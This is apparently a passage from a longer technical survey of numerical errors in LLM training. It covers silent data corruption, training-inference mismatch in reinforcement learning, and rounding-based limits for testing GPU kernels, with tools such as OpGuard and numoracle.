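Defective chips can return wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to figures cited in *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to such faults during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. The compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all healthy machines returned the same bits, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

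To measure the errors separately, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each attention or feed-forward computation in one experiment, and copied the correct weights across after each training step in another. Then they let the errors accumulate, first while training a model from scratch and then while fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six question-answering tasks.

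The gradient errors were fairly small, reaching 5.1% of the correct gradient's size on the worst machine. When models trained from scratch, the loss curves on all 15 faulty machines were nearly identical to those on healthy ones. Most fine-tuned models also did about as well as usual, but on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on three machines.

| Machine | Wrong values per billion in forward attention | Largest gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy | Loss spike |
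|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 90.8% | no |
| Node 11 | 28,900,000 | 5.1% | 90.6% | no |
| Node 10 | 4,780,000 | 1.0% | 90.0% | no |
| Node 7 | 2,130 | 0.8% | 90.3% | yes |
| Node 4 | 3.8 | 1.9% | 90.3% | yes |
| Node 6 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 0% | yes |

A low average error didn't guarantee a good model. Node 6 had the lowest error rate of the five faulty machines in the table but produced a useless model, while the two machines with the most errors had no spikes. Node 6's spike came near the end of fine-tuning, so the model had no time to recover. The other two machines also had spikes, but training stabilized afterward. The error columns come from separate experiments on a different model, and a machine's fault rate varies with its workload, so Node 6 may have made more errors during fine-tuning than the table suggests.

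Ma and colleagues also tested a standard check for such faults. For a product C = AB, it compares the sum of each row of C with the same sum computed directly from A and B, allowing for worst-case rounding error. The check flagged faults frequently on only one machine. The test ran in FP32, where some faults may have been rarer, but they concluded that repeating the computation may be the best way to detect faults reliably.

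Simulations also suggest that a fault's effect on training depends on its location. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in NVIDIA's H100 over 7,664 training runs. Training withstood rare faults, but faults in some circuits and number formats made it diverge even at moderate rates. Xia and colleagues flipped random bits in two small models. Faults in most forward computations caused a large but temporary jump in the loss. Faults in attention's queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training.

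These studies are only indirect evidence about kernels. Most of the real faults came in irregular bursts, whereas a kernel with biased rounding can make a similar error at every step.

### Weights that drift apart

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the losses on the faulty and healthy machines stayed close, but the weights steadily drifted apart. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most of the faulty machines, despite their very different error rates. Node 13 made no errors before step 450, but then its weights quickly drifted too. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault's main effect is to put training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

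If so, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how harmful an error is, which weakens an earlier argument about FlashAttention. In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden and colleagues at Meta and Harvard compared attention outputs in BF16 with a 64-bit result and found that FlashAttention's largest error was about ten times that of standard attention. They considered full matched runs too resource-intensive for large models, so they measured how far the weights of a text-to-image model drifted apart during training. Switching to FlashAttention changed the weights two to five times less than switching from FP32 to FP16, and no more than starting from different random weights.

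Golden and colleagues did not establish whether these deviations cause instability. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that the group hadn't shown a failure in a real training run, and describes a run that diverged, apparently because of FlashAttention's gradients.

### A race in an embedding kernel

A rare fault in a trusted kernel can be very hard to find from the loss. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run that trained a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert flagged the gradient norm. Engineers spent five days repeating runs, changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause.

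The fault was a seven-year-old race condition in PyTorch's backward kernel for the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token. Because of it, the kernel's result could depend on the timing of its threads. For rare patterns of tokens, the kernel corrupted a few rows of the gradient on one GPU. At the next step, the loss was about 4.5 and differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

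Zhou and colleagues don't show that the race made the final model worse, and the difference in loss stayed small over the next few hundred steps. Training may well have absorbed this error too. But the engineers couldn't know that until they had found the cause, and the loss curves were almost no help in finding it.

OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run bit for bit. It first removes harmless differences by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results. It then records a short fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each operation, such as a normalization or an attention block. Finally, it matches up the two records and finds the first operation where they differ, so engineers know where to start looking.

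When the embedding bug appeared in a later run, engineers used OpGuard to find it in about 15 minutes. ByteDance has used the tool on 20 production failures, and in every case it located the faulty operation or the first one to use its output. A separate mode that runs during normal training has found 21 faulty machines that had passed their manufacturers' checks. That mode slows training by at most 1%, while full debugging makes training take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long.

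Tolerances worked less well than exact comparison. Zhou and colleagues replaced the exact comparison with a tolerance and removed the controls on harmless differences. The tool then pinpointed the same operation as before in 10 of the 20 cases at a tolerance of 0.00001, and in 7 at 0.001. Because they changed both at once, the tolerance may not account for the whole decline. TTrace, an earlier tool that compares values within calibrated tolerances, flagged 11 of the 20 failures and missed very small corruptions.

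Exact comparison is easier with kernels designed to be reproducible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that return the same bits for a given input on every run and at every position in a batch, which DeepSeek wanted partly for debugging. To achieve this, DeepSeek had to give up split-K, the common way of dividing a long sum among cores.

Like any test for identical bits, the method can't validate a new kernel that adds numbers in a different but valid order. It also can't detect an error that both runs share. Two runs with FlashAttention-3 in its deterministic mode could match bit for bit while computing the same wrong gradients.

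## Reinforcement learning when two correct kernels disagree

Bit-for-bit agreement between two programs matters most in reinforcement learning, where training a language model usually involves two sets of kernels. The model writes several answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. An inference engine such as vLLM runs the model to generate these answers, because it generates text much faster than the training program (the trainer). The trainer then recomputes the probability of every token in the answers, updates the weights and copies them to the engine.

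The engine and the trainer have the same weights, so in exact arithmetic they would compute the same probabilities. But the engine produces one token at a time while the trainer processes a whole answer at once, so their kernels receive matrices of different shapes and add the same numbers in a different order. Many engines also use their own attention kernels or a lower-precision format.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The inference engine, which chose its most likely token at every step, generated "The problem states that". With the same weights, the trainer's most likely token after "states" was instead a colon and a line break, at 56% probability.

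### How small differences compound

Let q(y) be the probability that the engine gives an answer y, and p(y) the probability that the trainer gives it. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the differences in log-probability add up:

log q(y) − log p(y) = Σₜ [log q(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)]

If the log-probabilities from two kernels differ by 0.001 per token, always with the same sign, the total difference reaches 2 after 2,000 tokens. The two probabilities for the whole answer then differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.001 × √2,000, or 0.045, which changes the probability by less than 5%.

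The differences between the engine's and the trainer's log-probabilities inevitably lean toward one sign to some extent, even when the kernels' rounding errors are unbiased. The engine samples the tokens, so tokens that it rates as more probable than the trainer does appear more often. On average, its log-probabilities for its own answers are therefore higher than the trainer's, by an amount equal to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Thinking Machines measured a KL divergence of about 0.001 in a run that trained well. If that figure is per token, as is usual, the factor of e² is realistic.

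The engine's and trainer's probabilities can differ far more for a few tokens than for the rest. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes training collapses that began with a few tokens, or even one. The engine assigned such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer assigned it as little as 0.01, while the probabilities for the other tokens in the answer differed by about 0.001 on average. That one token can change the ratio for the whole answer by a factor of 40.

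Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that extreme tokens are especially common in mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary (dense) model, BF16 rounding could explain the whole difference between the two programs' raw scores. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can change which expert processes a token, which changes the input to every later layer.

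### Reweighting the answers

The usual training rule, the policy gradient, is

∇J = E_p[A(y) ∇log p(y)]

where J is the expected score, A(y) is how far answer y scored above or below average, and E_p is an average over answers drawn from p. Training on such answers is on-policy. When the engine writes them, they come from q instead, which makes the training off-policy. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers were doing this without knowing it. They found tokens to which the engine gave a probability of 1 and the trainer a probability of 0.

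Importance weighting corrects the average by multiplying each answer's contribution by p(y)/q(y). If the engine generates an answer twice as often as the trainer would, each copy gets a weight of one half. The correction is exact on average, but a few huge weights can dominate a batch. Yu and colleagues calculated that, on a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact per-token weights raised the upper bound on the gradient's random error to more than 20 times its unweighted value.

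Developers therefore limit the weights. Truncation replaces any weight above a cap C with C, and masking discards the token or answer. Both bring back some of the bias. Weights for single tokens vary less than weights for whole answers, but they leave out the difference that has built up over earlier tokens.

Yao and colleagues tested truncated token weights on a dense model with 32 billion parameters. A later version of their work, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that truncation improved ordinary BF16 training and kept training stable even with a heavily quantized engine. Several open-source training frameworks adopted truncation within weeks.

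### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that developers should reduce the mismatch instead of correcting for it. FP16 rounds eight times more finely than BF16. When the researchers scored the same model's answers with both the training and inference programs, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

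They then built a test for training methods by selecting 1,460 problems from a standard maths set, each of which a model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%.

| Format and correction | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, none | 73% and 84%* | collapsed |
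| BF16, truncated token weights | 82% and 88%* | collapsed |
| BF16, masked whole-answer weights | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | stable |

(*In two different training frameworks.)

The choice of correction hardly mattered in FP16. The advantage also held for a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Training was also stable with the trainer in BF16 and the engine in FP32, but generation took nearly three times as long.

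Qi and colleagues concede that very large models might overflow FP16's narrower range, a problem the test could not reveal. Small gradients can also round to zero, so the trainer has to multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterward.

### Kernels that return identical bits

The mismatch disappears if both programs return the same bits. Most inference engines can't reliably reproduce even their own results, because those results change with the number of simultaneous requests. Thinking Machines ran the same prompt through a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

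A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. For matrix products, Thinking Machines used one tile configuration for every shape, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention over a long text has to be split across several cores, so they fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

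They then matched the trainer's arithmetic to the engine's and compared three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Without correction, the reward collapsed, with a spike in the loss around step 318. Training went smoothly both with importance weights and with identical bits, and with identical bits the KL divergence was exactly zero. The experiment doesn't show that identical bits work better than weights.

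The Zero-Mismatch study provides stronger evidence. Its researchers built VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the VeXact run reached 0.753. A smaller dense model, trained with a different algorithm, held a reward of about 0.93 with VeXact and fell to 0.4 or lower with vLLM. The result was similar with two other random seeds. Truncating token weights and also rejecting whole answers came close to VeXact, but the researchers needed VeXact to know which settings worked.

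Thinking Machines' first version took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, and a better attention kernel cut this to 42. Standard vLLM took 26. Later projects have made the approach more practical. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* fixes the order of addition within and across GPUs, so the engine and trainer can split a model across different numbers of GPUs. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that generation time fell from 262 seconds to 5.4 in a system that also gained matching arithmetic, although much of the saving came from removing Python overhead.

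| Remedy | Reported cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Limited importance weights | an extra forward pass in common implementations | some bias, and users run the engine's version of the model, not the trainer's |
| FP32 engine, BF16 trainer | generation nearly 3 times slower | a small mismatch |
| FP16 in both programs | no loss of speed | a small mismatch and a risk of overflow |
| Identical kernels | generation took 1.6 times as long in Thinking Machines' test | differences from outdated weights in the engine |

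Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra forward pass accounts for about 25% of training compute, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward one. That 25% is a share of the new total, so the extra pass increases training compute by about a third.

### Is the mismatch the cause?

The VeXact runs show that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse, but other changes can prevent one too. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the collapse as an optimization problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. Switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its original value kept the mismatch small. They take this as evidence that the mismatch isn't just rounding noise, which would not depend on the size of the updates.

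They also noticed that the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000–4,000 near step 100. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, because each token adds a discrepancy and follows earlier tokens that the engine chose with slightly wrong probabilities. Tripling the length therefore raises the upper bound on the error ninefold. Repeatedly halving the learning rate after this growth stabilized the 4-billion-parameter model and one twice its size, with no change to the kernels.

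Zhang and colleagues' results conflict with Qi and colleagues' on more than FP16. In Zhang's comparison, truncated token weights were the only weighting method that prevented collapse, but they had failed in Qi's 1,460-problem test. Both findings may be right, because the models and data were different. Zhang and colleagues did not try identical kernels, which would have shown whether their model could collapse without any mismatch.

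Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. At any point in an answer, let q_v and p_v be the probabilities that the engine and the trainer give to the next token v. The average update is then

Σᵥ qᵥ ∇log pᵥ

If q equals p, this is the gradient of Σᵥ pᵥ. That sum is always 1, so the update is zero. Otherwise the update moves the trainer's probabilities towards the engine's. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift.

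Suppose rounding makes the engine give a token 51% when the trainer gives it 50%. Training pulls the trainer towards 51%. The engine receives the new weights, and if its bias is the same, it gives the token about 52%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts doesn't have this loop, which would explain why it tolerates much larger mismatches. Lower learning rates would slow the loop, as Zhang and colleagues' result suggests. Subtracting the average score from each reward, as most methods do, weakens the drift but doesn't remove it, because an answer that has started well still has an above-average expected score.

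Score centering subtracts the drift from each update and adds less than 1% to the running time. On a 30-billion-parameter model with an FP8 engine, training was stable for 800 steps even without it. When Marek and Ryabinin also stored the engine's keys and values in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while centering kept it stable. They suggest that milder mismatches cause the same collapse more slowly. This is plausible, since adding more noise to the engine's weights made several methods collapse sooner. But it is hard to disprove, because any stable run might have been too short.

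Outdated weights can also make the engine and trainer differ, even with identical kernels, because many systems let the engine continue writing long answers while the trainer updates the model. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated this effect from that of kernel differences by also running the trainer with the engine's old weights. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. With an up-to-date BF16 engine, its test accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%.

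| Correction | FP8 engine | Engine that kept its initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The numerical part of the mismatch stayed roughly constant, while the part from outdated weights grew with every update. Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch grow in a run with up-to-date weights, but the two results are compatible because 40 steps is too short to reach the kind of collapse they studied.

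### Agreement as a separate requirement

The two programs in these experiments can disagree without either having a faulty kernel. Before any reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter model on two maths competitions in BF16, FP16 and FP32, and no format was consistently best. Rounding hardly affected how well the model answered, but it affected training because the two programs rounded differently.

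Two kernels can both pass a test against a reference and still differ from each other by more than the test's tolerance. With PyTorch's default BF16 tolerance and a reference value of 2.0, outputs of 1.96875 and 2.03125 both pass, although they are 0.0625 apart, nearly twice the allowed error. If the value is a token's raw score before softmax, this gap changes the token's odds by 6%.

Making only one kernel more accurate may not help. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a trivial task in which a model earned more reward for shorter answers. Training failed to converge with the default FP32 setting, presumably because the engine used lower precision.

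Developers therefore need to compare the engine's token probabilities with the trainer's, using answers from the current model, and repeat this whenever either program gets a new kernel. Monitoring the trainer alone is not enough. In one of the vLLM runs that VeXact's developers studied, the KL divergence between the trainer's old and new probabilities looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

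A system that relies on identical bits also restricts what an automatic optimizer may change. If the optimizer chooses new tile sizes, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's matrix kernel, both the engine and the trainer have to adopt them. Comparing the engine's probabilities with the trainer's doesn't test the backward pass, which the engine doesn't have, so it would miss FlashAttention-3's faulty gradients.

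## Acceptance limits computed from rounding analysis

Comparing two kernels' outputs shows how much they differ, but not how much of the difference rounding could explain. Numerical analysts can use the inputs, number formats and operations to calculate how large a difference rounding could cause, and a tester can accept differences up to that size. Each output element then gets its own limit.

### Two bounds for a sum of products

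A matrix kernel computes each output as an inner product, s = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. Each multiplication and addition returns its exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. No product goes through more than n roundings, so the computed sum ŝ satisfies

|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|

as long as nu is below 1. The bound holds for any order of addition, which leaves a kernel's author free to regroup the sum.

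Higham and Mary's tighter bound treats the roundings as independent and zero on average. With a probability of at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2),

|ŝ − s| ≤ (exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1) × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|

The factor in front of the sum is very close to λ√n·u. The tester chooses λ, and a larger value widens the limit but makes a correct kernel less likely to exceed it.

For n = 4,096 and an FP32 accumulator, nu is 2^12 × 2^-24 = 2^-12, and the worst-case factor is 0.000244. The square root of n is 64, so with λ = 7 the probabilistic factor is 0.0000267, about nine times smaller. The chance that a correct kernel's error exceeds the probabilistic limit is at most about 1 in 5 million.

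Both factors multiply the sum of the absolute products, not the result. Suppose every product has a size of about 1, so that this sum is 4,096:

| Bound | Allowed error | Relative to a result of 4,096 | Relative to a result of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.0 | 0.024% | 200% |
| Probabilistic, λ = 7 | 0.11 | 0.0027% | 22% |

The result is 4,096 if all the products are positive, but it might be 0.5 if positive and negative products nearly cancel. As the result approaches zero, the allowed absolute error stays the same, so the allowed relative error grows without limit. A tolerance based on the output value can't account for this, because the output can be 0.5 whether or not large terms cancelled.

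The textbook matrix-vector kernel that KernelBench rejected for an error of 53.5 would pass under both limits, even though most of its error was probably bias. It added about a million positive products with a total near 262,000. For that sum, the worst-case limit is about 17,500, which is too loose to be useful, and the probabilistic limit with λ = 7 is about 112.

Long sums of positive numbers are a known weakness of the probabilistic approach. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, found that for long vectors of non-negative numbers, the error outgrew the limit they had derived for independent roundings. They also derived a limit that doesn't require independence but still assumes each error averages zero.

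### Rounding error or bug?

A developer can often tell from the worst-case bound alone whether a mismatch is a bug. *When AllClose Fails* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mistake in the code that Hugging Face's Transformers library uses to simulate a large batch by accumulating gradients from several small ones. In 2021 a developer noticed that the training loss changed with the batch size, but the difference was at first blamed on rounding. Hugging Face didn't fix the mistake until 2024.

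RENDER reruns a kernel and tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number. Additions and multiplications combine these intervals, and RENDER also widens the intervals for sums by the worst-case rounding bound. If the reference output lies inside the final interval, rounding can explain the mismatch. If not, the kernel or the compiler has a bug.

RENDER correctly classified all 20 mismatches collected from Triton users' reports, of which 16 were rounding errors and four were bugs. Rerunning each kernel in higher precision, the obvious alternative, got 15 right. On complete networks, RENDER classified six of seven cases correctly. In the seventh, a developer's handwritten tanh function was slightly inaccurate, and a later step magnified the error. The interval was wider than the error, so RENDER attributed it to rounding.

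### From a precision plan to a limit

Shi's tool, numoracle, computes tighter limits by following both kinds of bound through a whole operation.

The tester first writes the operation as a short program, much like PyTorch code, that specifies the number format for each step. For Liger-Kernel's RMSNorm, the program squares and sums the inputs and computes the scaling factor in FP32, rounds the scaled row to BF16, multiplies it by the weights and stores the result in BF16. This precision plan specifies every rounding that a kernel may perform, but it doesn't specify the order of each sum, the tile sizes, or whether the chip fuses a multiplication with the addition that follows. A split-K kernel that stores its partial sums in BF16 rounds more often than such a plan allows, so it counts as faulty unless the tester adds those roundings to the plan.

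A plan would also specify whether kernels may multiply in TF32 or must use FP32. This would settle whether the five Triton kernels that failed KernelBench's check because they used TF32 are correct.

Next, numoracle runs the program in 64-bit arithmetic on the same inputs as the kernel. For each value v, it keeps a guaranteed limit D on errors it cannot treat as random, and a record of the random errors and the roundings they came from. Each new rounding adds an error of up to u times the largest value the number could have. Later steps scale these errors as they would in the kernel.

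Errors from separate roundings partly cancel, so numoracle combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. When one rounding affects many elements, the resulting errors can't cancel, so numoracle adds them directly. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3/512 to BF16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds up the results. The rounded number is too large by 1/512, so the sum is too large by 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent would give a limit of 1.42 and fail every correct kernel. numoracle's limit is 17.1, which allows the error of 8.

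The limit for each output element is

B = D + min(W, λR)

where R is the combined scale of the random errors and W is their total if all of them are as large as possible and have the same sign. The factor λ is √(2 ln(8N/δ)), where N is the number of output elements and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm for the whole call. With a million outputs and δ set to one in a million, λ is about 7.7. For equal-sized errors, λR is then smaller than W only when about 60 or more separate roundings combine.

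Finally, numoracle accepts an output only if it is within B of v and is a value that correct rounding could have produced. Suppose the exact value before the final store is 3.902 and the error so far is at most 0.001. The neighbouring BF16 values are 3.890625 and 3.90625, and everything from 3.901 to 3.903 rounds to 3.90625, so that is the only acceptable output. A kernel that cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding would store 3.890625. numoracle rejects this value, even though its error of 0.011 is within both B, which is about 0.016, and PyTorch's default allowance of 0.062.

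This second check can detect biased kernels, such as one that cuts off digits and so always errs towards zero. Shi proves that if the error before the store is at most an eighth of the gap between neighbouring representable values, and the exact values are spread evenly within the gaps, the check rejects at least about a quarter of such a kernel's outputs. Testing a tensor with a few hundred elements would almost certainly detect the kernel.

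### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that each rounding error has mean zero, given the errors before it. This is plausible when the inputs have random low-order digits, but it fails for structured inputs such as a tensor of identical values. A real chip produces the same rounding errors every time it runs a given input, so the one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm is a probability under the statistical model of rounding error, not the rate of false alarms over repeated runs.

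The other assumptions are more practical:

- The chip's mathematical functions and matrix units stay within error limits that numoracle calibrates on each GPU, in under a minute.
- No value overflows, and no divisor could be zero within its error limit. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.
- The 64-bit calculation is itself accurate enough, which Shi tested against 100-digit arithmetic on most of the references.

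The tester's program and plan also have to be right. During development, one plan listed a product as FP32 when the kernel computed it in BF16, which caused a false alarm.

Calibration showed that the matrix units of both GPUs Shi used cut off digits when adding products, which biased their sums toward zero. For these units, numoracle drops the assumption that errors average zero and adds the largest possible loss to D. For 4,096 products on the newer chip, that loss is about 0.055% of the sum of absolute products, more than twice the textbook worst case.

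In a fixed-input mode, numoracle drops the zero-average assumption everywhere and uses D + W as the limit. The guarantee then holds for every input, as long as the other assumptions hold. Detection fell surprisingly little in the main tests, since the largest permitted error in these kernels usually comes from the final store, not from a long chain of roundings. The share of faulty Liger runs that numoracle caught fell from 93.4% to 89.7%, and it still caught, at least once, every planted fault it had caught before. Limits became two to three times wider for FP8 and 4-bit matrix products, and more than four times wider for cross-entropy, the usual loss function of language models.

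### Results on real kernels

Shi tested 13 Triton operators from Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM on two NVIDIA GPUs, an A100 and a newer RTX PRO 6000. On each GPU, numoracle raised no false alarms in 3,960 runs of the correct kernels or 30,000 runs of harmless variants, for example with different tile sizes or a different order of addition. PyTorch's default tolerances, by comparison, failed about a quarter of the correct Liger runs. Even if the numoracle runs had been independent, they could only rule out false-alarm rates above about 1 in 11,000, so they can't confirm a rate of one in a million.

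The faults were small changes to the source code, and 124 of them affected the output. A check caught a fault if, on the same input, it failed the faulty kernel and passed the correct one.

| Check | Faults caught (of 124) |
|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 |
| aiter's proposed formula | 83 |
| Each library's own tolerances | 77 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 59 |

PyTorch's defaults did worst because they rejected every correct vLLM kernel and so couldn't catch any faults there. The mix of faults also favours numoracle. Of the 124 faults, 80 lower precision, for example through an extra rounding or a coarser accumulator, while such faults made up less than 4% of those in Du and colleagues' study of KernelBench.

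Perhaps a more careful choice of tolerance would have done as well. To find out, Shi tuned 400 configurations on a separate set of runs. Some used one tolerance per operator and others one per output, with atol and rtol equal or chosen separately, a PyTorch or a 64-bit reference, and a safety factor from 1 to 16. For Liger's kernels, the best of them compared with numoracle as follows:

| Check | Main faults caught (of 53) | Faults caught on rows close to zero (of 22) |
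|---|---|---|
| Best tolerance with at most 1% false alarms | 31 | 16 |
| Best tolerance with at most 10% false alarms | 42 | 20 |
| numoracle, no false alarms | 50 | 22 |

When a tolerance was chosen with full knowledge of the correct runs and the faults, it caught 52 of the 53 faults, slightly more than numoracle. But on rows close to zero, it rejected at least half of the correct runs. For Unsloth and vLLM, numoracle's lead over the best tuned tolerances was small enough to be due to chance.

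The historical bugs are better evidence about real mistakes. Shi ran kernels from before and after nine past code changes. Eight corrected an accuracy fault, and numoracle detected all eight without failing any of the corrected versions. The ninth only added a rounding step to match Hugging Face's code, and numoracle accepted both versions. Four of the bugs concern precision in Liger-Kernel, which developers use for training:

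| Fault | Runs in which numoracle caught it | Runs in which the project's test at the time caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization saved row statistics in the input's format | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| RMSNorm converted to FP32 at the wrong steps | 149 of 160 | 0 of 80 |
| A fused output layer and loss kept a matrix product in the input's format | 128 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Cross-entropy stored a gradient in low precision too early | 49 of 80 | 20 of 40 |

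Kernels with drifted arithmetic passed the tests of a widely used training library. The study compares only kernel outputs, so it doesn't show whether any model trained worse because of these kernels.

On deliberately difficult inputs, 634 of 17,016 runs per GPU (3.7%) were inconclusive. All of them tested FP16 activation functions whose outputs were so close to the format's maximum that the error limit extended past it. The accepted chance of a false alarm also can't be made arbitrarily small, because at one in a billion, numoracle could no longer certify a quarter of the correct vLLM runs.

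Checking the outputs, excluding the 64-bit calculation, took a median of about 80 times as long as running the kernel on either GPU. On the newer GPU, the check and the 64-bit calculation together took about 21 milliseconds, compared with 0.09 to 0.17 milliseconds for Liger's kernels. This is fast enough for a test suite but too slow to run at every training step. The references for Liger's kernels took 10 to 29 lines of code each, and the one for Mamba2 took 145, including its helper functions.

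### Faults that a single run cannot expose

Three of the eight faults that numoracle missed put the small constant ε in the wrong place in a normalization. On ordinary rows, this changes the output by about one part in a million. That change is lost in the final rounding to BF16 or FP16, and in FP32 it falls within the large allowance for the GPU's approximate functions. On rows close to zero, the misplaced ε changes the output by orders of magnitude, and numoracle caught it every time.

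A fourth fault rounded Liger's loss once more than the plan allows, but the error stayed within the limit. A fifth, in Unsloth's rotary embedding, made the kernel more accurate. The last three, in vLLM's kernels, did not change the largest error.

Shi notes that if a faulty kernel's output on some input is one that a correct kernel could also have produced, any check that accepts every correct output must accept it. A limit tight enough to reject that output would also fail a correct kernel that returned the same values. The tester has to try another input or look at more of the output to catch the fault. In Liger's cross-entropy kernel, for example, two faults showed up in the losses of individual rows but not in the average loss.

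If a kernel shifted every value in the same direction by slightly less than the computed error limit before storing it in BF16, all its outputs would pass. For a sum of 4,096 positive products, the largest such shift is about 0.003% with the probabilistic bound and 0.055% with numoracle's allowance for matrix units. PyTorch's default BF16 tolerance would allow a shift of 1.6%. A computed limit therefore reduces the consistent bias that can pass by a factor of 30 to 600, but doesn't eliminate it.

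The gap between a correct kernel's error and its limit also varies between operations. In simulated correct kernels, the worst element's error was typically 97% to 99% of its limit for normalizations and 88% for matrix products, but only 5% for cross-entropy. A search that rewards speed could therefore find cross-entropy kernels that are much less accurate but still pass.

Adding up signed errors over many runs might reveal a bias that a single run can't. Two of the missed vLLM faults cut off digits instead of rounding, and their errors leaned towards zero in 95% to 97% of runs. But correct kernels can be biased too. The gradient from Unsloth's correct rotary embedding deviated in the same direction in every run, and correct normalization kernels leaned one way in 56% to 64% of runs. Such a test would need a calculated limit on legitimate bias, which Shi leaves to future work.

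numoracle also can't determine whether the plan is good enough for training. In the GPT-2 runs that collapsed under BF16 attention, the forward kernel returned correctly rounded outputs, and the collapse came from reusing them in the backward pass. The faulty FlashAttention-3 gradients would probably also pass if the plan described the kernel as written, though this is untested because none of the 13 operators was an attention kernel. In the example with four keys, where the kernel returned −24 instead of 0, rounding the score gradients to BF16 allows an error of up to about 64. But a developer who saw that limit on a gradient that should be 0 would have good reason to change the plan.

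### An adversary inside the accepted region

A computed limit is public, so someone could design a deviation to fit inside it. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TAO*, a system (called NAO in an earlier version) for customers who rent computing power and can't see whether the provider ran the right model. The provider commits to a result, and anyone who gets a different one can challenge it. The two sides then narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix product.

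TAO can judge that operation by computing a rounding limit for each element, using either the worst-case bound or the probabilistic bound with λ = 4. The probabilistic bound holds for each sum with at least 99.93% probability, so in theory hundreds of outputs in a million could exceed it. numoracle avoids this by setting λ for the whole call.

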